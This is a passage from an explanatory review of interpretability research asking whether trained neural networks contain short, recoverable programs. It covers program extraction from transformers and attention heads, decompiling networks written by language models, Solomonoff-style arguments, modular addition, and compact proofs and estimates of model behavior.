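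A program counts as a success if it makes the same predictions as the original model on at least 90% of test inputs, at every position that mattered in training. Whether Huang and colleagues found one depended strongly on whether the model could handle longer inputs than it had seen. They trained the models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of up to 150:

| Type of task | Handles longer inputs | Tasks | Short program found |
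|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The table includes only the model that did best on longer inputs for each task, so it doesn't show how often training leads to a short program. At least one failure came from the assumption that layer normalization has a fixed scale. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep, but the model for depth 3 did not work with the fixed scale. Some of the models that failed on longer inputs yielded a program when it had to match them only on the training lengths, but others still did not.

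The number of lines is a poor measure of length in bits. A line that uses a library matrix needs only the matrix's name, but a line with a learned matrix has to include every entry. With 100 possible tokens, that can be 10,000 numbers. One program for copying strings has a variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three tokens, which would be 17,576 entries for an alphabet of 26 letters. In the program for sorting, one function matched nothing in the library. Huang and colleagues inspected it and saw that it picks out the largest entry of its input, but the program still contains that piece of the network, so a sender would have to transmit its weights. For programs near the 90% threshold, the sender would also have to transmit corrections.

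Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a whole language model has a short RASP program, because its training text is so varied. Parts of a language model might have one. The copying program above works like an induction head, a mechanism that researchers have found in real language models.

### Code for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses real language models but writes programs only for their attention weights. At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can read from. A program takes a sentence as text and predicts this distribution. The programs therefore describe part of the network's internal computation, not its input-output behavior.

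The researchers recorded each attention head's weights on simple children's stories and summarized the strongest 2.5%. They gave the summary to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that reproduces the pattern. They then gave the model some of the function's best and worst predictions and had it revise the function once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

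To score a program, they add up the smaller of the predicted and actual weights for every pair of positions, and divide by the sum of the larger ones:

match = Σ min(actual, predicted) ÷ Σ max(actual, predicted)

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the first token, a program that puts all its attention on the previous token scores 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%. A score of 67% means that a fifth of the attention is in the wrong place.

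The average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. These scores use the best program in the whole collection for each head, which was nearly always written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves averaged 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. Many heads are easy to match because they attend mainly to the first token. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, was harder to describe.

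A better test is to run the model with the programs in place of the heads' own attention patterns. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16%, or about 0.21 bits per token. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

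The paper's own control experiment weakens that conclusion. Deleting the same heads gave almost the same accuracy on the questions as replacing them with programs, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Accuracy on those questions is therefore weak evidence of whether the programs are right. Perplexity is more informative. Replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every fraction tested in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Replacing the first 5% to 10% of heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity more than tenfold, so using a bad program can be much worse than deleting the head.

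Even a perfect program for an attention pattern replaces few weights. A GPT-2 head computes its pattern with about 98,000 weights, so replacing that computation in a quarter of the model's 144 heads makes 3.5 million of its 124 million weights unnecessary. The other 97% are still in use, including those that determine what information a head copies. Some programs may also rely on outside knowledge, since they can call spaCy, a software library whose standard grammar parsers are themselves trained networks. Part of the description is then in the library.

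### Programs written into weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small neural networks without training them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and then tried to recover programs from the weights.

One of the networks plays a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against bricks. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

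Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to GPT-6 Astra. Both could analyze the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network. Within about six minutes, each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 test states. They also succeeded without any information about the game. The same approach worked on written networks that play badly, one of which scored 1 point, compared with about 500 for GPT-6 Astra's. The recovered programs reproduced these networks' flaws.

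The network had a short description even before anyone decompiled it. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Specifying their positions takes about 4,900 bits, and their values take another 13,000 at 16 bits each, compared with 328,000 bits for all the weights at the same precision. The recovered programs also match the design that GPT-6 Astra described when it wrote the network, so Goworek and colleagues mostly recovered a program that had already been translated into weights.

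Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found similarly simple weights in networks that language models wrote for 20 unpublished games. When the language models could also choose the architecture, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The experiment encouraged such weights because its rules forbade fitting them to data. Ordinary programs under similar limits solved 91% of episodes, compared with 79% for the networks.

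The three parts of the account look very different from one method to the next:

| Method | Kind of network | Length of the program | Behavior reproduced | Weights still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Small recurrent networks | 11 lines for binary addition | Exact on 32 of 62 tasks | None if solved, otherwise all |
| Discrete Transformer | Built for extraction | Under 20 lines in the simplest cases | Exact on 20 of 24 integer tasks | None, apart from constants in the formulas |
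| D-RASP | Small ordinary transformers | As few as 3 lines, plus any learned matrices | At least 90% of inputs on 17 of 28 tasks | Any functions that have no match in the library |
| Attention programs | Language models | One function per head | Perplexity rises by 16% or more with a quarter of heads replaced | About 97% in GPT-2 |
| Decompiled Breakout network | Written by a language model | One Python program | All 49,189 states in the test | None |

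### Game players trained by reinforcement learning

Goworek and colleagues compared the two written Breakout networks that played well, by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with a network trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights through trial and error. Only 4% and 6% of the written networks' weights were nonzero, with median sizes of 10 and 30. Nearly all of the trained network's weights were nonzero, with a median size of 0.08, so listing only those weights would barely shorten its description.

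Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written. Nobody appears to have published a decompilation of the PPO-trained network. Its many small weights do not rule out a short program, because MIPS and D-RASP also start from networks with ordinary trained weights. But they succeeded on tasks with exact rules that the networks had learned well. A faithful program for a mediocre game player would also have to reproduce its mistakes, which may not follow a simple pattern.

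Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked GPT-6 Astra to interpret them from the weights alone. It worked out where objects appear on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but it mostly missed how the games work. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for instance, it found all nine holes but not the action that hits a mole. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) likewise found no case in which a language model learned something from trained weights that a simple statistic had missed. Larger networks may also be harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that GPT-6 Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

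Training may also fail to find the solutions that language models write. Lehmann took the architectures designed by the language model that wrote the best solutions and trained them from scratch, and they solved only 1% of episodes. A larger training budget might have helped, but the result suggests that a short program can fit an architecture even when training doesn't easily find it.

A broader comparison suggests that the origin of the weights is only part of the difficulty. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems that involve building, changing or analyzing small networks. It solved all 478 in which a program had constructed the weights. In one set, it had to calculate how many steps a recurrent network with six hidden counters would take before its outputs repeated, which could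 be more than 10 trillion. It solved all 20 cases by reading the length of each counter's cycle from the weights, without running the network.

Of GPT-6 Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. It still solved about three-quarters of all the problems with trained weights, and 94% of those that did not depend on unseen data. Most failures came from problems that required predicting a network's behavior on unseen photographs or other real data. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 14 of 15 photograph problems from the tasks on which the earlier model had done worst, compared with 1 for GPT-6 Astra. However, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani did not ask for a program that reproduces a whole trained network.

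The closest published case for a trained player may be *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which rewrites a neural policy as a short logic program. The task was small enough to calculate exactly how well the network and the program play, and the program did at least as well. Matching the network's score is a weaker requirement than decompilation, because a program can earn the same score through different moves. The approach worked less well for continuous control, where decision trees gave better results for their size.

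Some trained networks may have no short program to recover. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, without giving it any images, to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and training a network of the same design gave 97%. The gap suggests that much of what the trained network learned comes from the examples and is hard to state as rules, though it does not prove that no short program exists.

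## Whether training finds short programs

Some trained networks have short descriptions, since researchers have extracted programs from them. A broader hypothesis is that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works because it tends to find short programs. Furman (2026) argues for this at length in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, but notes that the idea is not new and that many people at leading AI companies already hold some version of it.

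Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, as a logic gate does. A lookup table does not qualify, because it handles the whole input in one step. Every network is a program in the trivial sense that a computer can run it, but Furman claims that training sets up a simpler program within the network, much as an engineer configures a general-purpose chip to act as a particular circuit.

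The hypothesis can refer to any of three claims:

- Short function: the function that the network learns has a short description. This concerns input-output behavior.
- Short mechanism: the network computes that function by a short program. This concerns the weights and the computation they carry out.
- Recoverable mechanism: people can find that program.

If a network stores every answer to a simple arithmetic task, the function it computes has a short description, but its mechanism does not. Researchers may also be unable to recover a mechanism that does exist. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience, such as disabling single transistors, to a microprocessor running Atari games, and did not learn how it worked. Furman argues that networks may look messy for the same reason, because researchers examine them at the wrong level.

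### The argument for the hypothesis

The argument starts from an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by comparing the total weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation. A program 10 bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight.

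This learner has a guarantee that requires no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose a rival predictor has a program of K bits and assigns the data the probability q(x). The rival is one of the hypotheses in the sum, so M(x) is at least about 2^(−K) × q(x), and therefore

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/q(x)) + K

apart from a constant. Encoding the data with Solomonoff's predictions takes at most about K bits more than encoding them with the rival's, no matter how much data there is. But no computer can calculate M, and the known approximations take exponential time. Furman's hypothesis is that gradient descent does something similar by other means, and he supports it with three further premises.

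Networks can express efficient programs. If a function has an efficient circuit of logic gates, a network of comparable size can compute it. By a well-known theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but for arbitrary smooth functions the number of weights grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d/r), where ε is the error, d the number of inputs and r the smoothness. For an error of 0.1 and r = 2, that is 100,000 weights for 10 inputs and 10⁵⁰ for 100. Networks handle images with a million inputs, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary.

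Another premise is that training favors simple programs. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier that worked well on new images, then trained the same network on randomly assigned labels. The network fitted the random labels perfectly too, but learned nothing that applied to new images. Its size therefore cannot explain why it generalized from the real labels. Furman's explanation is that only the real labels have a short program. The bias toward simple programs could come from the degeneracy that the local learning coefficient measures, because simple programs would fill more of the space of possible weights.

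The last premise comes from interpretability and is the only direct evidence for short mechanisms. In InceptionV1, for instance, a car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many later detectors share the same early edge detectors. Furman acknowledges that such clean results are rare. He also notes that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. If a network's weights change gradually until it no longer has a subroutine, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

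### Modular addition

The best-understood example is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In a typical experiment, the network trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

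Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what the network had learned. With P as the divisor and k as a whole number called the frequency, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/P, and store the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. Add the two angles with the standard identities, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
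3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

To add 5 and 4 with P = 7 and k = 1, the angles are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The identities give a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These belong to the angle 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the number 2, the correct remainder. The scores are:

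| Answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With P = 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies.

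Several kinds of evidence support this account. The network's embedding contains the sines and cosines, which are absent early in training and appear around the time the network starts to generalize. Researchers can read the coefficients of the identities off the weights. Removing the frequencies that the algorithm uses makes the answers less accurate, while removing the others does not.

A table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the answers to the training pairs alone about 26,000. The algorithm needs only a few formulas and a choice of frequencies, which takes 22 bits for five out of 56, for example. All three claims therefore hold for this network, although the program it learned is not the shortest in every language. In Python, the trigonometric version is much longer than "(a + b) % 113", which takes 13 characters.

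The example explains less about why training finds short programs in general. The stored answers and the algorithm fit the training pairs about equally well, so training error did not cause the switch from one to the other. Furman attributes the switch to weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, and questions how far that explanation extends beyond this setting.

### A theorem about the shortest network

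Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that finding a short enough network would suffice for generalization. Their data come from what they call a simple neural program, which works with nonnegative whole numbers and can add, subtract, compare, choose between two values and repeat a block of statements in a for loop. It cannot use arrays, while loops or recursion.

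They show how to turn any such program into a network with ReLU units. To test whether a whole number x is zero, for example, the network computes

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x)

For x = 0 this gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and for x = 3 it gives 4 + 2 − 6 = 0. The construction handles a loop by repeating the same layers many times, with a counter that switches off the surplus copies. All the copies together have a short description in a code that can express repetition. For a program with L statements and V variables that never exceed B, the network's description length is at most a constant times L³V² log B.

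Now take n random examples that the program has labeled, and choose the shortest network that fits all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, it errs on at most a share ε of new examples from the same source if

n = (c × L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

where c is a constant. The proof counts networks. If two networks disagree on more than a share ε of inputs, they agree on n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are few short networks, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any two of them disagree that much and still both fit the data. The program's own network and the shortest network are both short and both fit, so they must agree on nearly everything.

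Testing whether a number is prime takes 11 statements and 9 variables, with B equal to the square of the largest input N. (The printed program returns 1 for composite numbers, so its last comparison should be reversed.) If c were 1, an error of 1% for numbers up to a million would require about 300 million examples, far more than there are numbers. But the requirement grows only with the logarithm of N, so for numbers up to 10¹⁵, about 750 million examples would be enough, less than a millionth of the numbers. An error of 1% in this range would be a substantial improvement on always answering "not prime", which would be wrong about 3% of the time.

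Chatterjee and Sudijono point out that the theorem gives no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search, and that it does not cover training by gradient descent. The proof also works for networks slightly longer than the shortest, so gradient descent would only have to find a fairly short one. But the code gives short descriptions to weights that are whole numbers in repeated blocks, which ordinary training rarely produces. Even the network that learned modular addition would probably have a long description in this code.

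The theorem also does not show that the shortest network works like the program that labeled the data. If that program tested for primality and all the examples happened to be composite, the shortest network would give the same answer to every input. The theorem therefore links a short function to generalization but does not show that the network's mechanism is short.

### Short programs that training misses

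Gradient descent cannot always find the shortest program. Suppose the correct output is 1 when an odd number of five particular bits, out of 100 input bits, are 1. This function has a very short description, since naming the five bits takes only 26 bits. But learning it takes on the order of 100⁵, or 10 billion, steps, because no smaller set of bits gives any information about the answer. A commenter on Furman's essay recalls a similar result for images, in which a network had to report whether an odd number of k simple visual judgments were true. Training stopped working at around k = 4, but worked up to k = 20 when the training data also included the answers to the individual judgments.

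Pseudorandom functions from cryptography are an even clearer case. Each has a short program and a short secret key, yet its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Solomonoff induction would learn such functions from little data, but gradient descent could not learn them in a reasonable time without breaking the encryption that depends on them.

Furman agrees, and pseudorandom functions are one of his own favorite examples. He guesses that a Bayesian account, in which training favors simple programs because more settings of the weights implement them, may be about 80% of the explanation. The rest depends on the path training takes. One speculative idea is that simple programs lie on the way to related complex ones, so gradient descent can build a program in stages. On this view, training finds short programs that can be reached by small improvements.

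### Objections to the essay

Other commenters questioned what the hypothesis means. One pointed out that networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so as programs they are equally long. This commenter suggested replacing "short programs" with "simple functions", especially since two networks that compute the same function generalize equally well. Furman replied that the effective program is a separate level between the weights and the function. In Furman's view, gradient descent works on the mechanism that the weights currently implement, so two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training.

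A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab found the thesis nearly trivial, since fitting a curve and searching for a program are both searches for a function. Furman answered that polynomial regression also searches for a function, but only within a narrow class that a person chose in advance. Deep learning searches a class that includes essentially every efficient program, and Furman found it surprising that this works at all. The commenter then asked who would deny this, but expected networks to be only roughly modular, like biological systems, with "crazy coupling and fragility". This is a weaker prediction than that training finds a short program, because describing the coupling adds bits to the program's length.

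The hypothesis also competes with other explanations of generalization. Some researchers think networks generalize because gradient descent tends to settle where the loss is flat. Others credit the mathematics of very wide networks, which behave like simpler models during training. One commenter noted that generalization also depends on the choice of architecture and on adding altered copies of the training examples, neither of which a universal preference for short programs would obviously predict. As a partial answer, the commenter suggested that the constant in Kolmogorov complexity matters more when data are scarce. An architecture would then act like a programming language, affecting which programs are short. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers can choose the language afterwards to suit the result.

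### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A very short program can do addition, so addition is a fair test of whether language models learn one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance.

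About 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 over 16 layers, were enough for each arithmetic operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, or to a first number within a certain range. Each rule adds a little to the score of the correct answer, and together they usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

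Their interventions support the account. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. For individual prompts, switching off the neurons whose rules applied did much more damage than switching off the same number of other neurons. If the model used one general algorithm, the damage from removing part of it should not depend on whether the numbers in a sum are even or fall within a given range.

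This mechanism takes fewer bits to describe than a table of sums but more than an algorithm for addition. A table of all sums up to 1,000 would take about 5 million bits. If each neuron's rule takes 50 bits, 3,200 rules take 160,000 bits, which is about 30 times shorter than the table but more than 1,000 times longer than a one-line program for addition. The true figure is probably higher, because many neurons stay inactive on some prompts that fit their rule, and a full description would have to list those exceptions.

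Training did not replace the heuristics with something shorter. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint with good performance, 23,000 steps into training. They then developed gradually until training ended at step 143,000, without a sudden switch like the one in modular addition.

Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rules themselves, and a different set might have revealed more structure. Other work from 2024 found that models fine-tuned on addition use Fourier features, as in modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as only part of the mechanism. None of the four models they tested is recent, and all of them read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes column addition difficult. A model that reads digits separately might learn a shorter method.

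### One picture, two mechanisms

A network can also produce exactly the right output from a poor internal representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so a single image shows the network's entire input-output behavior. The activity of each hidden neuron can also be shown as an image.

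One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of the next generation from 15 candidates. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew the chosen pictures, adding neurons and connections as it went. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers, reset the weights to random values and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The retrained network's picture is practically identical to the original.

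The two networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Only 24 of its neurons add a pattern that earlier layers lack. The trained network has many more patterns, most of them irregular, and shows no symmetry until its output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, while changing weights in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to anything recognizable.

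Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of mechanism a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one rule, and entangled because changing one property alters others. They considered whether the network might look orderly in different directions, as superposition would suggest. They found no such order in the principal components, and changing the weights in random directions still produced meaningless distortions. These results make a hidden short program less likely but do not exclude one.

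The function is equally short in both cases, so the experiment shows that a short function does not guarantee a short mechanism. How far this result applies to larger models is less clear. The detailed comparison covers only three pictures. The network was also trained on every pixel, so it never had to generalize, whereas the modular addition network was trained with some examples missing and a penalty on its weights. But if simplicity comes from the way weights map to functions, as Furman suggests, some of it should have appeared here too.

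For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer mostly behavioral evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. This suggests its method of adding depended on the objects. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but as the skull shows, correct answers don't show whether the mechanism has changed. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) therefore proposes an additional training loss that favors regular patterns like those in Picbreeder networks, on the hypothesis that good representation requires such regularity.

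### What would count against the hypothesis

"Training finds short programs" is too vague to refute, because one can always point to some network in which it did. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the same problem with the claim that networks represent features as directions. If the claim covers only some features, no single counterexample can refute it, so a testable claim has to name a feature. The survey also distinguishes between being able to read a feature from an activation and the network using that feature. A testable version of the program hypothesis would name a task, a network, a programming language and a maximum program length, and would require the network to use the program.

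A language model contains memorized facts, so a very short program can't reproduce the whole model. The hypothesis that training finds short programs can apply at most to skills, such as arithmetic or matching brackets.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a short mechanism for a single skill by removing parts of the mechanism. The damage should spread over all inputs that need the skill if the network uses a general rule, but fall on particular groups of inputs if it uses a collection of special cases. On this test, modular addition supports the hypothesis that training finds short programs, and arithmetic in Llama 3 8B counts against it. Another test is performance outside the training range. A network that has learned a general program for sorting should also sort lists somewhat longer than those it was trained on, unless its architecture prevents it.

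Failure to recover a program is weaker evidence, as the microprocessor example shows. It would be stronger evidence if the same method reliably recovered programs of similar length that someone had written into networks of the same size and architecture. The method would then have a known success rate, and repeated failure on trained networks would suggest that they contain no such program.

Parities and pseudorandom functions refute the claim that training finds the shortest program whenever one exists. The weaker claim, that training finds short programs that gradient descent can reach, is testable only if researchers can calculate before training which programs those are. Otherwise they could explain any failure by saying the program was out of reach.

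## Measuring the explanation itself

A complete record of the arithmetic a network performs on an input is a perfectly faithful explanation of its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts such a record as valid but criticizes its lack of simplicity. Researchers have proposed two ways to measure how much another explanation improves on it. One is the length of a proof about the network's input-output behavior that starts from the weights and uses the explanation. The other is the number of bits needed to describe the parts of the network's computation and their connections, and to translate those parts into terms people understand.

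### Proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP block. The models' average accuracy over all possible inputs is 99.92%, and the researchers tried to prove lower bounds on that accuracy.

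Each proof combines a computation with a written argument. The computation takes a model's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues approximate a proof's length by counting the computation's arithmetic operations.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the model works. The model's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, largely regardless of their order in the input, and copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

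One proof uses this structure to check far fewer inputs. Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right on an input if it is right on every simpler version of it, which keeps the largest and the last number and has at most one other value. Still shorter proofs simplify parts of the model and assume that whatever the simplification leaves out does as much damage as it can. The last column below counts the free numbers that a proof has to fill in by inspecting the model, which is close to a description length:

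| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Simpler versions of each input | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Worst case over small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Most parts simplified | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The cruder sums lose information because they add worst cases taken separately for each part of the model. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving what the parts share into one term before taking minimums, which doubles the accuracy they can prove.

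The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof based on simpler inputs took less than two minutes and showed that average accuracy is at least 88.4%.

A shorter proof generally gives a looser bound on accuracy, much like the tradeoff between rate and distortion. Among proofs of the same length, a tighter bound indicates a more faithful interpretation. Several of the proofs treat the attention scores as one simple pattern, and they gave tighter bounds for models whose scores fit that pattern more closely. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between models.

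### How small errors compound

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one pattern accounts for almost all of the variation in the scores. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and calculated how much the remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores. In the model they examined most closely, the remainder changes the difference by less than 1.85. This is harmless because neighboring numbers' scores differ by about 7, roughly four times as much.

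Finding that figure exactly means multiplying the matrices, which the shortest proofs cannot afford. Cheaper methods give only upper limits:

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 |
| Largest stretching factor of the product | 10.7 |
| Product of the four largest stretching factors | 43 |
| Limits on differences, combined one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Product of the four matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 |

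A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The largest stretching factors of the four remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. But the product of the matrices stretches no direction by more than a factor of 7.6. The two figures would match only if each matrix turned its most stretched direction into the one that the next matrix stretches most. These remainders look like noise, so their directions do not line up that way, but Gross and colleagues know no way to prove it without heavy computation. The final limit equals about 390 steps between neighboring numbers, and it is useless because the inputs span only 63.

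All of this happens within one attention head. If each layer of a deeper network made the bound on the error four times looser, ten layers would make it about a million times looser. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a residual can have little effect on the network's average performance and still make any guarantee about that performance too weak to be useful.

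### Modular addition without checking every pair

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to transformers with an MLP block. Their models add numbers modulo 59. Like the network described earlier, they place numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead of combining their angles, so the MLP block has to double the angle of the average. Earlier researchers had run the block on every pair of numbers and confirmed that it does this, but their check didn't explain how.

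Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out numerical integration. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k (in units of 2π/59), the relevant identity is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct remainder.

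The curve's slope is limited, so the spacing of the neurons' angles limits the error of each rectangle. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the size of the network, without running every pair. For the four frequencies of the main model, the proven limits on the error of the nonlinear part were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, but the proof does not take this into account.

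The interpretation was also incomplete. When the two points lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the center, and the scores for all answers are weak. A formula with this weakness explained 86% of the variance in the model's scores, while one without it explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the gap to weaker signals at twice each main frequency, which help in those cases. In 100 of 151 training runs, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the interpretation requires.

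### Estimates in place of bounds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that provable guarantees will not work for large networks, because proofs must allow for every possible interaction between parts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no further structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the best estimate unless someone finds a pattern. For the models that pick the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike the bounds, though, these estimates are not guaranteed, and newly discovered structure can show that they are wrong.

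*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network. If a neuron's input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output after ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would take about 3,400 random inputs to estimate that average with a typical error of 0.01. For a whole network, the method carries averages, variances and covariances from layer to layer, and adds higher-order statistics when it needs more accuracy.

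Wu and colleagues prove that their method is about n times faster than sampling for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, once the target error is small enough. They also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. At equal compute, across seven orders of magnitude, their estimates were more accurate than those from sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

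These networks had random weights, however. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, where the goal is to handle trained networks. Training may create structure that a few statistics don't capture. When ARC published *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report, it had only a partial solution for two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained.

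Knowing the structure would help most with rare events. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities from about three million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

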